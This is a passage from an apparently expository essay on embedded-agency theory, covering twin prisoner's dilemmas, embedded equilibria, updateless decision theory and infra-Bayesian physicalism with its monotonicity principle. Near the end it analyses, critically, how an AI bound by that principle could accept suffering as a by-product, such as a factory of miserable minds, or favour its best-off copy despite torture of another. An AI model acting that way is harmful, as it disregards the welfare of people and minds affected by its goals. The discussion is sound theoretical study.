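Cooperating is better if 3p > 5 − 4p, which is true when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The agent in the table has p = 0.8, so it expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. Against a known copy, p is 1, so cooperating pays 3 and defecting pays 1. An agent that thinks the other's choice is independent of its own always expects more from defecting.

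The players don't need to be told that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that repeat the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so the threat of retaliation doesn't affect its choice. Each starts with some probability that the other is a copy, and assumes that if it isn't, its policy was drawn independently from a common prior. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

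Suppose the probability that the other agent is a copy starts at 10%. The prior over policies puts 5% of its weight on policies that always defect. The other 95% halves after each round, because half of it was on policies that would have cooperated in that round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Weight of policies that defect in all of them | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
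| 0 | 100% | 10% | defect |
| 1 | 53% | 17% | defect |
| 2 | 29% | 28% | defect |
| 3 | 17% | 40% | defect |
| 4 | 11% | 50.4% | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If their initial probability of facing a copy had been 4% instead of 10%, it would never have risen above about 45%, because mutual defection cannot rule out the policies that always defect, and both agents would have defected forever. Whether these two agents end up cooperating or defecting therefore depends on the initial probability their designers choose.

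### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that the cooperating twin makes a mistake. The players choose at the same time, so neither choice can affect the other. Defecting yields a reward of 5 instead of 3 if the other twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. On this view, an agent that cooperates gives up reward for evidence that its twin will cooperate too.

The agents' own hypotheses support part of this objection. In every universe they consider for the repeated game, the players choose independently once the history is fixed. Their choices are linked only through each agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. A causal agent could use the same mixture ρ without updating it on the action it is considering.

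Meulemans and colleagues reply that the link is still real, because it comes from whatever made the agents alike. An agent that ignores it predicts its twin badly and gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3. They also make the practical argument that present-day predictive models estimate what usually accompanies an action, and are hard to adapt to estimate what an intervention would cause.

The practical reason is about what is easy to build, so it doesn't show that the choice is rational. The argument from payoffs is strong for exact copies, but the rule behind it applies much more widely. It makes the robot with two doors accept a penalty for opening the left one, only because robots in generous worlds usually open that door. Anyone who accepts the rule because of the twins must also accept this result or explain how the cases differ. Functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses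 the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, might treat the two cases differently. Meulemans and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players' policies stay the same when one player considers a change. Meulemans and colleagues replace it with the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent treats its own actions as evidence about what the others will do. Each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and its predictions match what happens. In the ε-version, the predictions only need to be within ε of the truth.

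They prove that agents reach this state under the following conditions:

- The agents repeat a game forever, see each other's past actions and know their own payoffs.
- Each agent's mixture gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent's own policy.
- Each mixture gives every possible history a positive probability, so that the agent can evaluate any action.
- Each agent plays an embedded best response.

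For any ε > 0, there is then a time after which the agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε.

A similar theorem covers agents that see only part of their world and have to learn what is rewarded. In that setting, the concept of a subjective embedded equilibrium excludes almost nothing, because any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is such an equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent can keep a bad policy because it wrongly expects a change to go badly, like the two players of matching pennies who never left their patterns. The theorem guarantees that the agents' predictions come true, but the agents may still do badly.

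The objective counterpart, called an embedded equilibrium, gives all agents the same rule for what a change of policy would imply. They need this rule because when an agent is certain to cooperate, the probability of the other's choice if the agent defects is undefined. Suppose both twins cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ. As δ shrinks to zero, the probability that the other defects if the agent does stays at 1, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If instead the agent defects alone with probability δ, its twin always cooperates. Defecting would then give the agent a payoff of 5, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

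In the limit, both rules predict the same play, so the agents can't use their observations to choose between them. The theorist has to supply the rule, for example from knowledge that the agents share genes or a designer. In repeated games, agents that all start with the same mixture eventually play approximately as in an embedded equilibrium.

Random actions would provide evidence about the rule, and that evidence would favour defection. An agent that sometimes defects at random will at times defect while its twin cooperates, and will see that this yields a payoff of 5. Kim and Lee prove that groups of AIQI agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, which in a one-round prisoner's dilemma means defection. A defender of evidential reasoning could answer that a random defection is not evidence of what a twin does when the agent defects deliberately.

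A dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that considers the hypothesis that its environment copies its action and presents the copy as the other player's move. If two such agents give this hypothesis enough initial weight, they come to cooperate, each wrongly believing that it causes the other's choice. Outside the simple repeated game, the subjective equilibria of dualistic and embedded agents are mathematically the same.

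Meulemans and colleagues think the embedded agent's reasons are still better, because a preference for short programs supports the belief in a copy, while the copying environment is ad hoc. This defence seems weak, since a program that repeats its input is one of the shortest there is, so AIXI's prior would give it considerable weight.

### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. To turn one into an agent, developers usually start with its predictions and then train it to repeat whatever earned rewards in the past. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this works badly among other learning agents, whose past behaviour is a poor guide to their future behaviour. They suggest that the agent should keep predicting text and actions together, including how it and the others will change, and use those forecasts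 to choose its actions.

The framework is meant as an idealised model of agents that predict others' behaviour from their own. Many agents already run on the same base model, so each could reasonably treat its own decisions as evidence about what the others will decide.

None of the convergence theorems applies directly to these systems. The theorems concern exact Bayesian mixtures that contain the true universe, whereas a trained network only approximates the patterns in its data. If those data come from people, the network learns which outcomes accompany people's actions, and these may differ from the outcomes of the network's own actions. Meulemans and colleagues claim that the framework could set a "gold standard" for agents that learn together, but they have not shown this.

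### How much of the embeddedness problem this solves

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, describe universal AI as "theoretically well understood". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, who also include Hutter, fills a large gap in that theory. With reflective oracles, its agents can learn to predict worlds that contain themselves and their equals. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an alternative to these oracles exists, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

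This solves the prediction part of the problem, but the agents still have unlimited computing power, like AIXI. They need it because even a one-step planner must work out its expected reward over a mixture that includes all computable universes. Also as in AIXI, their actions and percepts come already labelled, from fixed lists, so an agent that gains a camera or spreads to a second computer doesn't fit this format.

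The third feature is that the agent has no hardware. A universe can include a computer that overheats, and the agent can learn that it tends to lose the prizes in the Heating Up game. But like reflective AIXI, the agent produces no heat when it reasons, so it can't decide to win by thinking less. Orseau and Ring's final definition accounts for the heat, but it lacks the separate actions and percepts that the proofs about twins and equilibria rely on.

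## Finding oneself by one's program instead of one's place

Hutter's observer program finds an observer by its place in the world. An agent that knows its own source code could look for that code instead. It would then be present wherever the code runs, whether in one robot, a thousand copies or someone else's simulation, and would not need to specify their locations.

### Choosing for every copy at once

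Wei Dai's updateless decision theory starts from this idea. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post, Dai considers a program S that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must output a string Y. Every world that runs S on X then continues with Y, so the program chooses for all those worlds together. It picks

$$Y^*=\arg\max_{Y}\sum_{E}P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

Each E is a list of complete histories, one for each world the designers care about. P_Y(E) is the probability of that list if S outputs Y, and U(E) is its utility. The program never uses X to update the probabilities of the worlds. It can ignore any world that its choice doesn't affect.

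Suppose engineers copy a robot and put the two copies in rooms that look the same from inside. Each copy must press a red or a green button. They run the same program on the same input, so they press the same color.

| Both press | Reward in room 1 | Reward in room 2 | Total | Smaller reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| green | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A selfish robot that reasons about its place needs a probability p of being in room 1. It expects 10p + (1 − p) from red and 4 from green, so it presses red if p is above 1/3. Dai's program presses red if U is the total of both rewards and green if U is the smaller reward, so it does not need p.

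The designers must still choose U. If they weight the reward in room 1 by w and the other by 1 − w, the program presses red when w is above 1/3, so w affects the choice in the same way as p. This makes Adlam's "caring measure" an explicit part of the agent's goals. *Anthropic Decision Theory* applies this approach to puzzles such as the presumptuous philosopher. It also covers agents who merely believe that their decisions are linked, since believing this can make it true.

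Suppose the walls show the room numbers and the robots get a reward only if they press different buttons. A program that works out its output for each number separately has no reason to prefer red in room 1. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a version that avoids this problem by first finding the table of outputs, one for each possible input, that has the highest expected utility. It does this before it receives any input. Each robot then looks up its own entry, and the table might give red for 1 and green for 2.

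Ignoring what one has learned can be costly. Dai applies the rule to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money. Dai's program pays the $100, because a policy of paying gains an average of (10,000 − 100)/2, or $4,950, over both outcomes.

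In ordinary problems the program behaves as if it had updated. For example, if it forecasts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, its best policy after one red ball is to give the next ball a 4/9 probability of being red, as Bayes's rule does.

The theory assumes that the program can recognise where S runs in a world. That is easy if the world is a piece of code that calls S by name, but the laws of physics contain no reference to S. Dai also leaves open how the program should assign probabilities to the results of computations it hasn't finished.

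### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) defines what it means for a world to run a program. The definition uses an unusual kind of belief, designed for agents that cannot describe their whole world.

In her interview with Filan, Kosoy discusses a string whose even-numbered bits follow a rule an agent could learn, while its odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent can describe. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips. If two-thirds of them are 0, none of its hypotheses is right about the whole string, and its errors on the odd bits can stop it from learning the rule for the even ones.

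An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses a set of probability distributions, which can include every way the odd bits might behave. It judges an action by its lowest expected reward across the set. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 30% and 60%. It values the bet at 0.3 and prefers a certain payment of 0.4. An agent that averaged over the range would value the bet at 0.45 and take it. If the true distribution is in the set, the infra-Bayesian agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least what it calculated.

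The agent can hold many such sets as separate hypotheses, each with an ordinary prior probability. It assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

### The bridge transform

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of a list of programs. The agent is uncertain about the outputs because it has not run all the programs. Such a hypothesis can also represent the state of the world as depending on a program's output, as a calculator's display depends on the result of a calculation.

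The bridge transform determines which programs the world runs under such a hypothesis. It adds a set α of all the combinations of outputs consistent with the physical world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revision of the theory, illustrates this with the product 7 × 9. If all the combinations in α give 63, the world runs the calculation. If some give 16 and others 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, which means that nobody has calculated it or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

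In simple cases, we can test a proposed α in three steps:

1. Check that α contains the actual outputs.
2. Replace the actual outputs with any other combination in α, and leave the physical state as it is.
3. Check that the hypothesis allows the result. If it ever doesn't, reject α.

Consider a world with one lamp, which is either dark or lit, and one program, which outputs 0 or 1. The agent doesn't know the output. Suppose the lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1. If the lamp is dark, the world can't leave the output open, because replacing 0 with 1 would give a dark lamp with an output of 1, which the hypothesis forbids. So α can contain only the actual output, and the world runs the program.

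If the lamp is dark whatever the output, the same replacement gives a combination that the hypothesis allows. The world therefore need not run the program. If the lamp depends on the output only partly, the world runs the program with some minimum probability:

| Chance of a lit lamp if the output is 0 | Chance of a lit lamp if the output is 1 | Probability that the world runs the program |
|---|---|---|
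| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 80% | at least 50% |
| 0% | 0% | anything from 0% to 100% |

In the middle row, the lamp is lit at least 30% of the time and dark at least 20% of the time, whatever the output. The remaining 50% of the probability depends on the output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the minimum is always the total variation distance between the two distributions, which for a single lamp is the difference between the two chances of it being lit.

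The method needs the agent's beliefs to be sets of probability distributions, not single distributions. Suppose the agent gave each output a probability of exactly 50%. Replacing every 0 with a 1 would change the probabilities to 0% for 0 and 100% for 1. This would contradict the agent's belief even if the lamp is always dark, so practically every program would count as running.

### How the agent finds itself

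The agent's own program, G, is among the programs on the list. G takes the agent's history h (its actions and observations so far) and outputs the next action. Kleene's theorem guarantees that the agent can have a copy of G's code. If a world runs G on h, an agent with that history exists in that world. The agent can therefore compare a hypothesis with its memories without knowing where in the world it is.

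To choose a policy π, the agent calculates

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)=\sum_i \zeta_i\,\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[L]$$

and picks the policy with the smallest result. Here ζ_i is the prior probability of hypothesis i. The maximum covers every distribution θ that the bridge transform of that hypothesis allows and in which G acts as π prescribes. L is the loss, which depends on what the programs output and which of them the world runs.

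As in Dai's theory, the agent chooses for all its copies together. But Kosoy and Appel make it responsible only for copies whose memories are real, meaning that the world also ran G at each earlier step of the history. Someone could build a copy with false memories of actions that G would never have taken. An agent that had to allow for such copies could not trust its own memory, and so could not learn.

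### Compared with an observer program

In Hutter's pair (q, s), the observer program s contains the observer's address and the code that turns physics into observations. The physicalist agent doesn't need an address, such code or a separate bridge hypothesis, because its observations are the inputs on which the world runs the agent's program G.

Finding oneself by one's program changes which hypotheses are simple. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a physicalist hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when a towel covers the camera would need roughly as many extra bits as the agent's source code contains. Universes whose inhabitants write the agent's string also lose the advantage of a short link, although Kosoy and Appel don't claim that this rules out such attacks.

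The agent can also use its own existence as evidence. AIXI assumes that it exists, so a theory gains nothing by explaining AIXI's origin. A physicalist hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. If it contains none, the agent can ignore it, because the agent's policy makes no difference there. A theory such as evolution, which makes the agent's existence likely, therefore has more influence on its choices. A world so large that it runs G on every possible history has little influence, because everything happens there whatever the agent does.

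But the theory requires an agent that has source code. AIXI has none because no program computes it, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a physicalist version. The agent must also start with beliefs about the outputs of programs and how the physical world depends on them. Describing these beliefs takes bits, so some of the description length of s may have moved into the hypothesis. The total still seems shorter if one general rule can connect physics to all programs, since an observer program works for only one observer. Nobody has calculated the length of either the rule or an observer program for a realistic world.

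AIXI could in principle learn to behave like a selfish physicalist agent, because its prior covers every computable way of predicting observations. But the physicalist way depends on the agent's source code, and a highly intelligent agent needs a long program, so it would give this way of predicting little weight at the start. Intelligent physicalist agents likewise give little weight to a world that really is divided into agent and environment.

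### What counts as running a program

Oesterheld objected that we have no test for whether a physical process carries out a given algorithm. The bridge transform is such a test, but it is controversial because it checks only whether the world depends on a program's output. If merge sort and insertion sort always produce the same list, a world that contains the list counts as running both, whichever steps produced it. A printed table of a robot's decisions also counts as running the robot's program on those inputs, even if the table carries out no steps.

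A stricter view would require the right internal steps, and perhaps that the system would have responded correctly to other inputs. This excludes the printed table, but we must then decide how detailed the steps have to be. A looser view accepts any mapping from an object's states to a program's states, so a rock could count as running almost any program. The bridge transform avoids that result, because a mapping invented afterwards does not make the rock depend on the program's output. Whether dependence is enough matters most for minds, because someone who thinks a mind requires a process will not accept a record of its outputs as equivalent.

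Whether a program counts as running also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the lamp is always dark but the agent is already certain that the program outputs 1. Its hypothesis then allows no other output, so the program counts as running. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the world, so its knowledge of the output is a physical trace of that output. Another agent who knew this should agree that the world runs the program. Kosoy and Appel suggest that whether a program is running may be objective in this sense, but they have not proved it.

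Whether the agent concludes that the world runs its program also depends on how it divides its beliefs into hypotheses. Suppose it gives equal probability to a lamp that shows the program's output and a lamp that shows the opposite. If these are two hypotheses, the world runs the program under both. If they are one hypothesis with a random element, the lamp is lit half the time whatever the output, and the program need not run. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis before combining them. This gives a definite answer, but someone still has to decide what counts as one hypothesis.

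### Goals about computations

The loss depends on computations because hypotheses can describe physics in different terms. An agent with goals about atoms would not know what to want if it discovered that the world consists of quantum fields. The list of programs and their outputs stays the same when the physical theory changes.

Kosoy and Appel show how to translate some goals into this form. An agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life treats a stretch of the game's history as real if the world runs the computations that produce it, and counts the gliders in that stretch. If the goal concerns diamonds instead, the designers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define a diamond, and treat that theory like the rules of the game. Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to do this if the theory involves randomness.

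This gives one possible answer to Soares's question of how to score an agent that is inside its world, but it requires everything of value to be a computation. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond would satisfy the diamond-seeking agent just as well as a physical one. When and where a computation takes place would matter only through its effects on other computations. Many people would deny that the value of a diamond lies in a computation, and some would also deny this about people.

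### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a world runs a program, but not that it doesn't. When the lamp is always dark, α may contain both outputs or only the actual one. Kosoy and Appel allow the second possibility because a closer look at the world might reveal some small feature that depends on the program.

Together with worst-case reasoning, this restricts what an agent can want. Suppose it can have only two experiences, a pleasant one in a green room and a painful one in a red room, and its designers assign these losses:

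| Experiences that the world runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 |
| red only | 5 | 5 |
| green only | −5 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The agent can never rule out that the world runs more computations than it can see, so it uses the highest loss in any row that includes at least the same experiences. It then gains nothing by preventing the red room. This is the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer, other things being equal, that the world run fewer computations. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself never increases its loss.

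Kosoy and Appel's loss function for selfish agents illustrates this, because it counts only the copy that does best. In the two-room example, such an agent presses red because one copy then gets 10 instead of 4, and it would do so even if pressing red meant torture for the other copy.

Most people think that some lives are worse than no life, so the principle seems to conflict with human values. Kosoy and Appel offer four replies, roughly in order of plausibility:

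- Humans are not perfect physicalists, and we may need a separate theory for agents like us.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- Nobody can be certain what follows death. An agent that seems to prefer death to suffering may really expect something better than nothing.
- We should accept the principle and its odd consequences.

The third reply turns a preference into a factual belief, which seems wrong for someone who is sure that death is the end and still prefers it to torture. Kosoy and Appel also argue that an AI following the principle might do little harm in practice. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then much else would already have gone wrong. This argument overlooks suffering as a by-product. If a factory full of miserable minds helped to produce something the agent valued, their misery would count against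 the factory only if it used up resources the agent wanted for something else. Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, whose mathematics Kosoy devised. The transform starts from the largest sets α that the original test allows and adds only what consistency requires. A program then counts as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. If the lamp is always dark and the agent knows nothing about the output, the program doesn't count as running. Designers can now assign any losses to the red and green rooms, and a selfish agent no longer has to care only about its best-off copy.

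The revision gives up a goal of the original proposal, that learning more should only ever rule possibilities out. If the agent with the dark lamp learns that the program outputs 0, the output is no longer open, so the program now counts as running, although the agent was previously certain that it wasn't. Kosoy and Appel's point about physical traces makes this less strange, because an agent that has learned the output carries a record of it. But the agent's earlier certainty was still unjustified. A world can always contain some undiscovered feature that depends on a program, so it is hard to see how any agent could become confident that a program is not running.

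The largest remaining gap is a theory of learning. Nobody has shown that a physicalist agent would eventually do nearly as well as one that knew the true hypothesis from the start, or even settled how to define that standard. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian agents in general "pretty weak", but suggests the theory may be a step towards better ones. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the original transform to work out which computations a quantum world runs, but describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". Even the 2025 revision says formal guarantees will probably need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, which Orseau and Ring's agents cannot take for granted.
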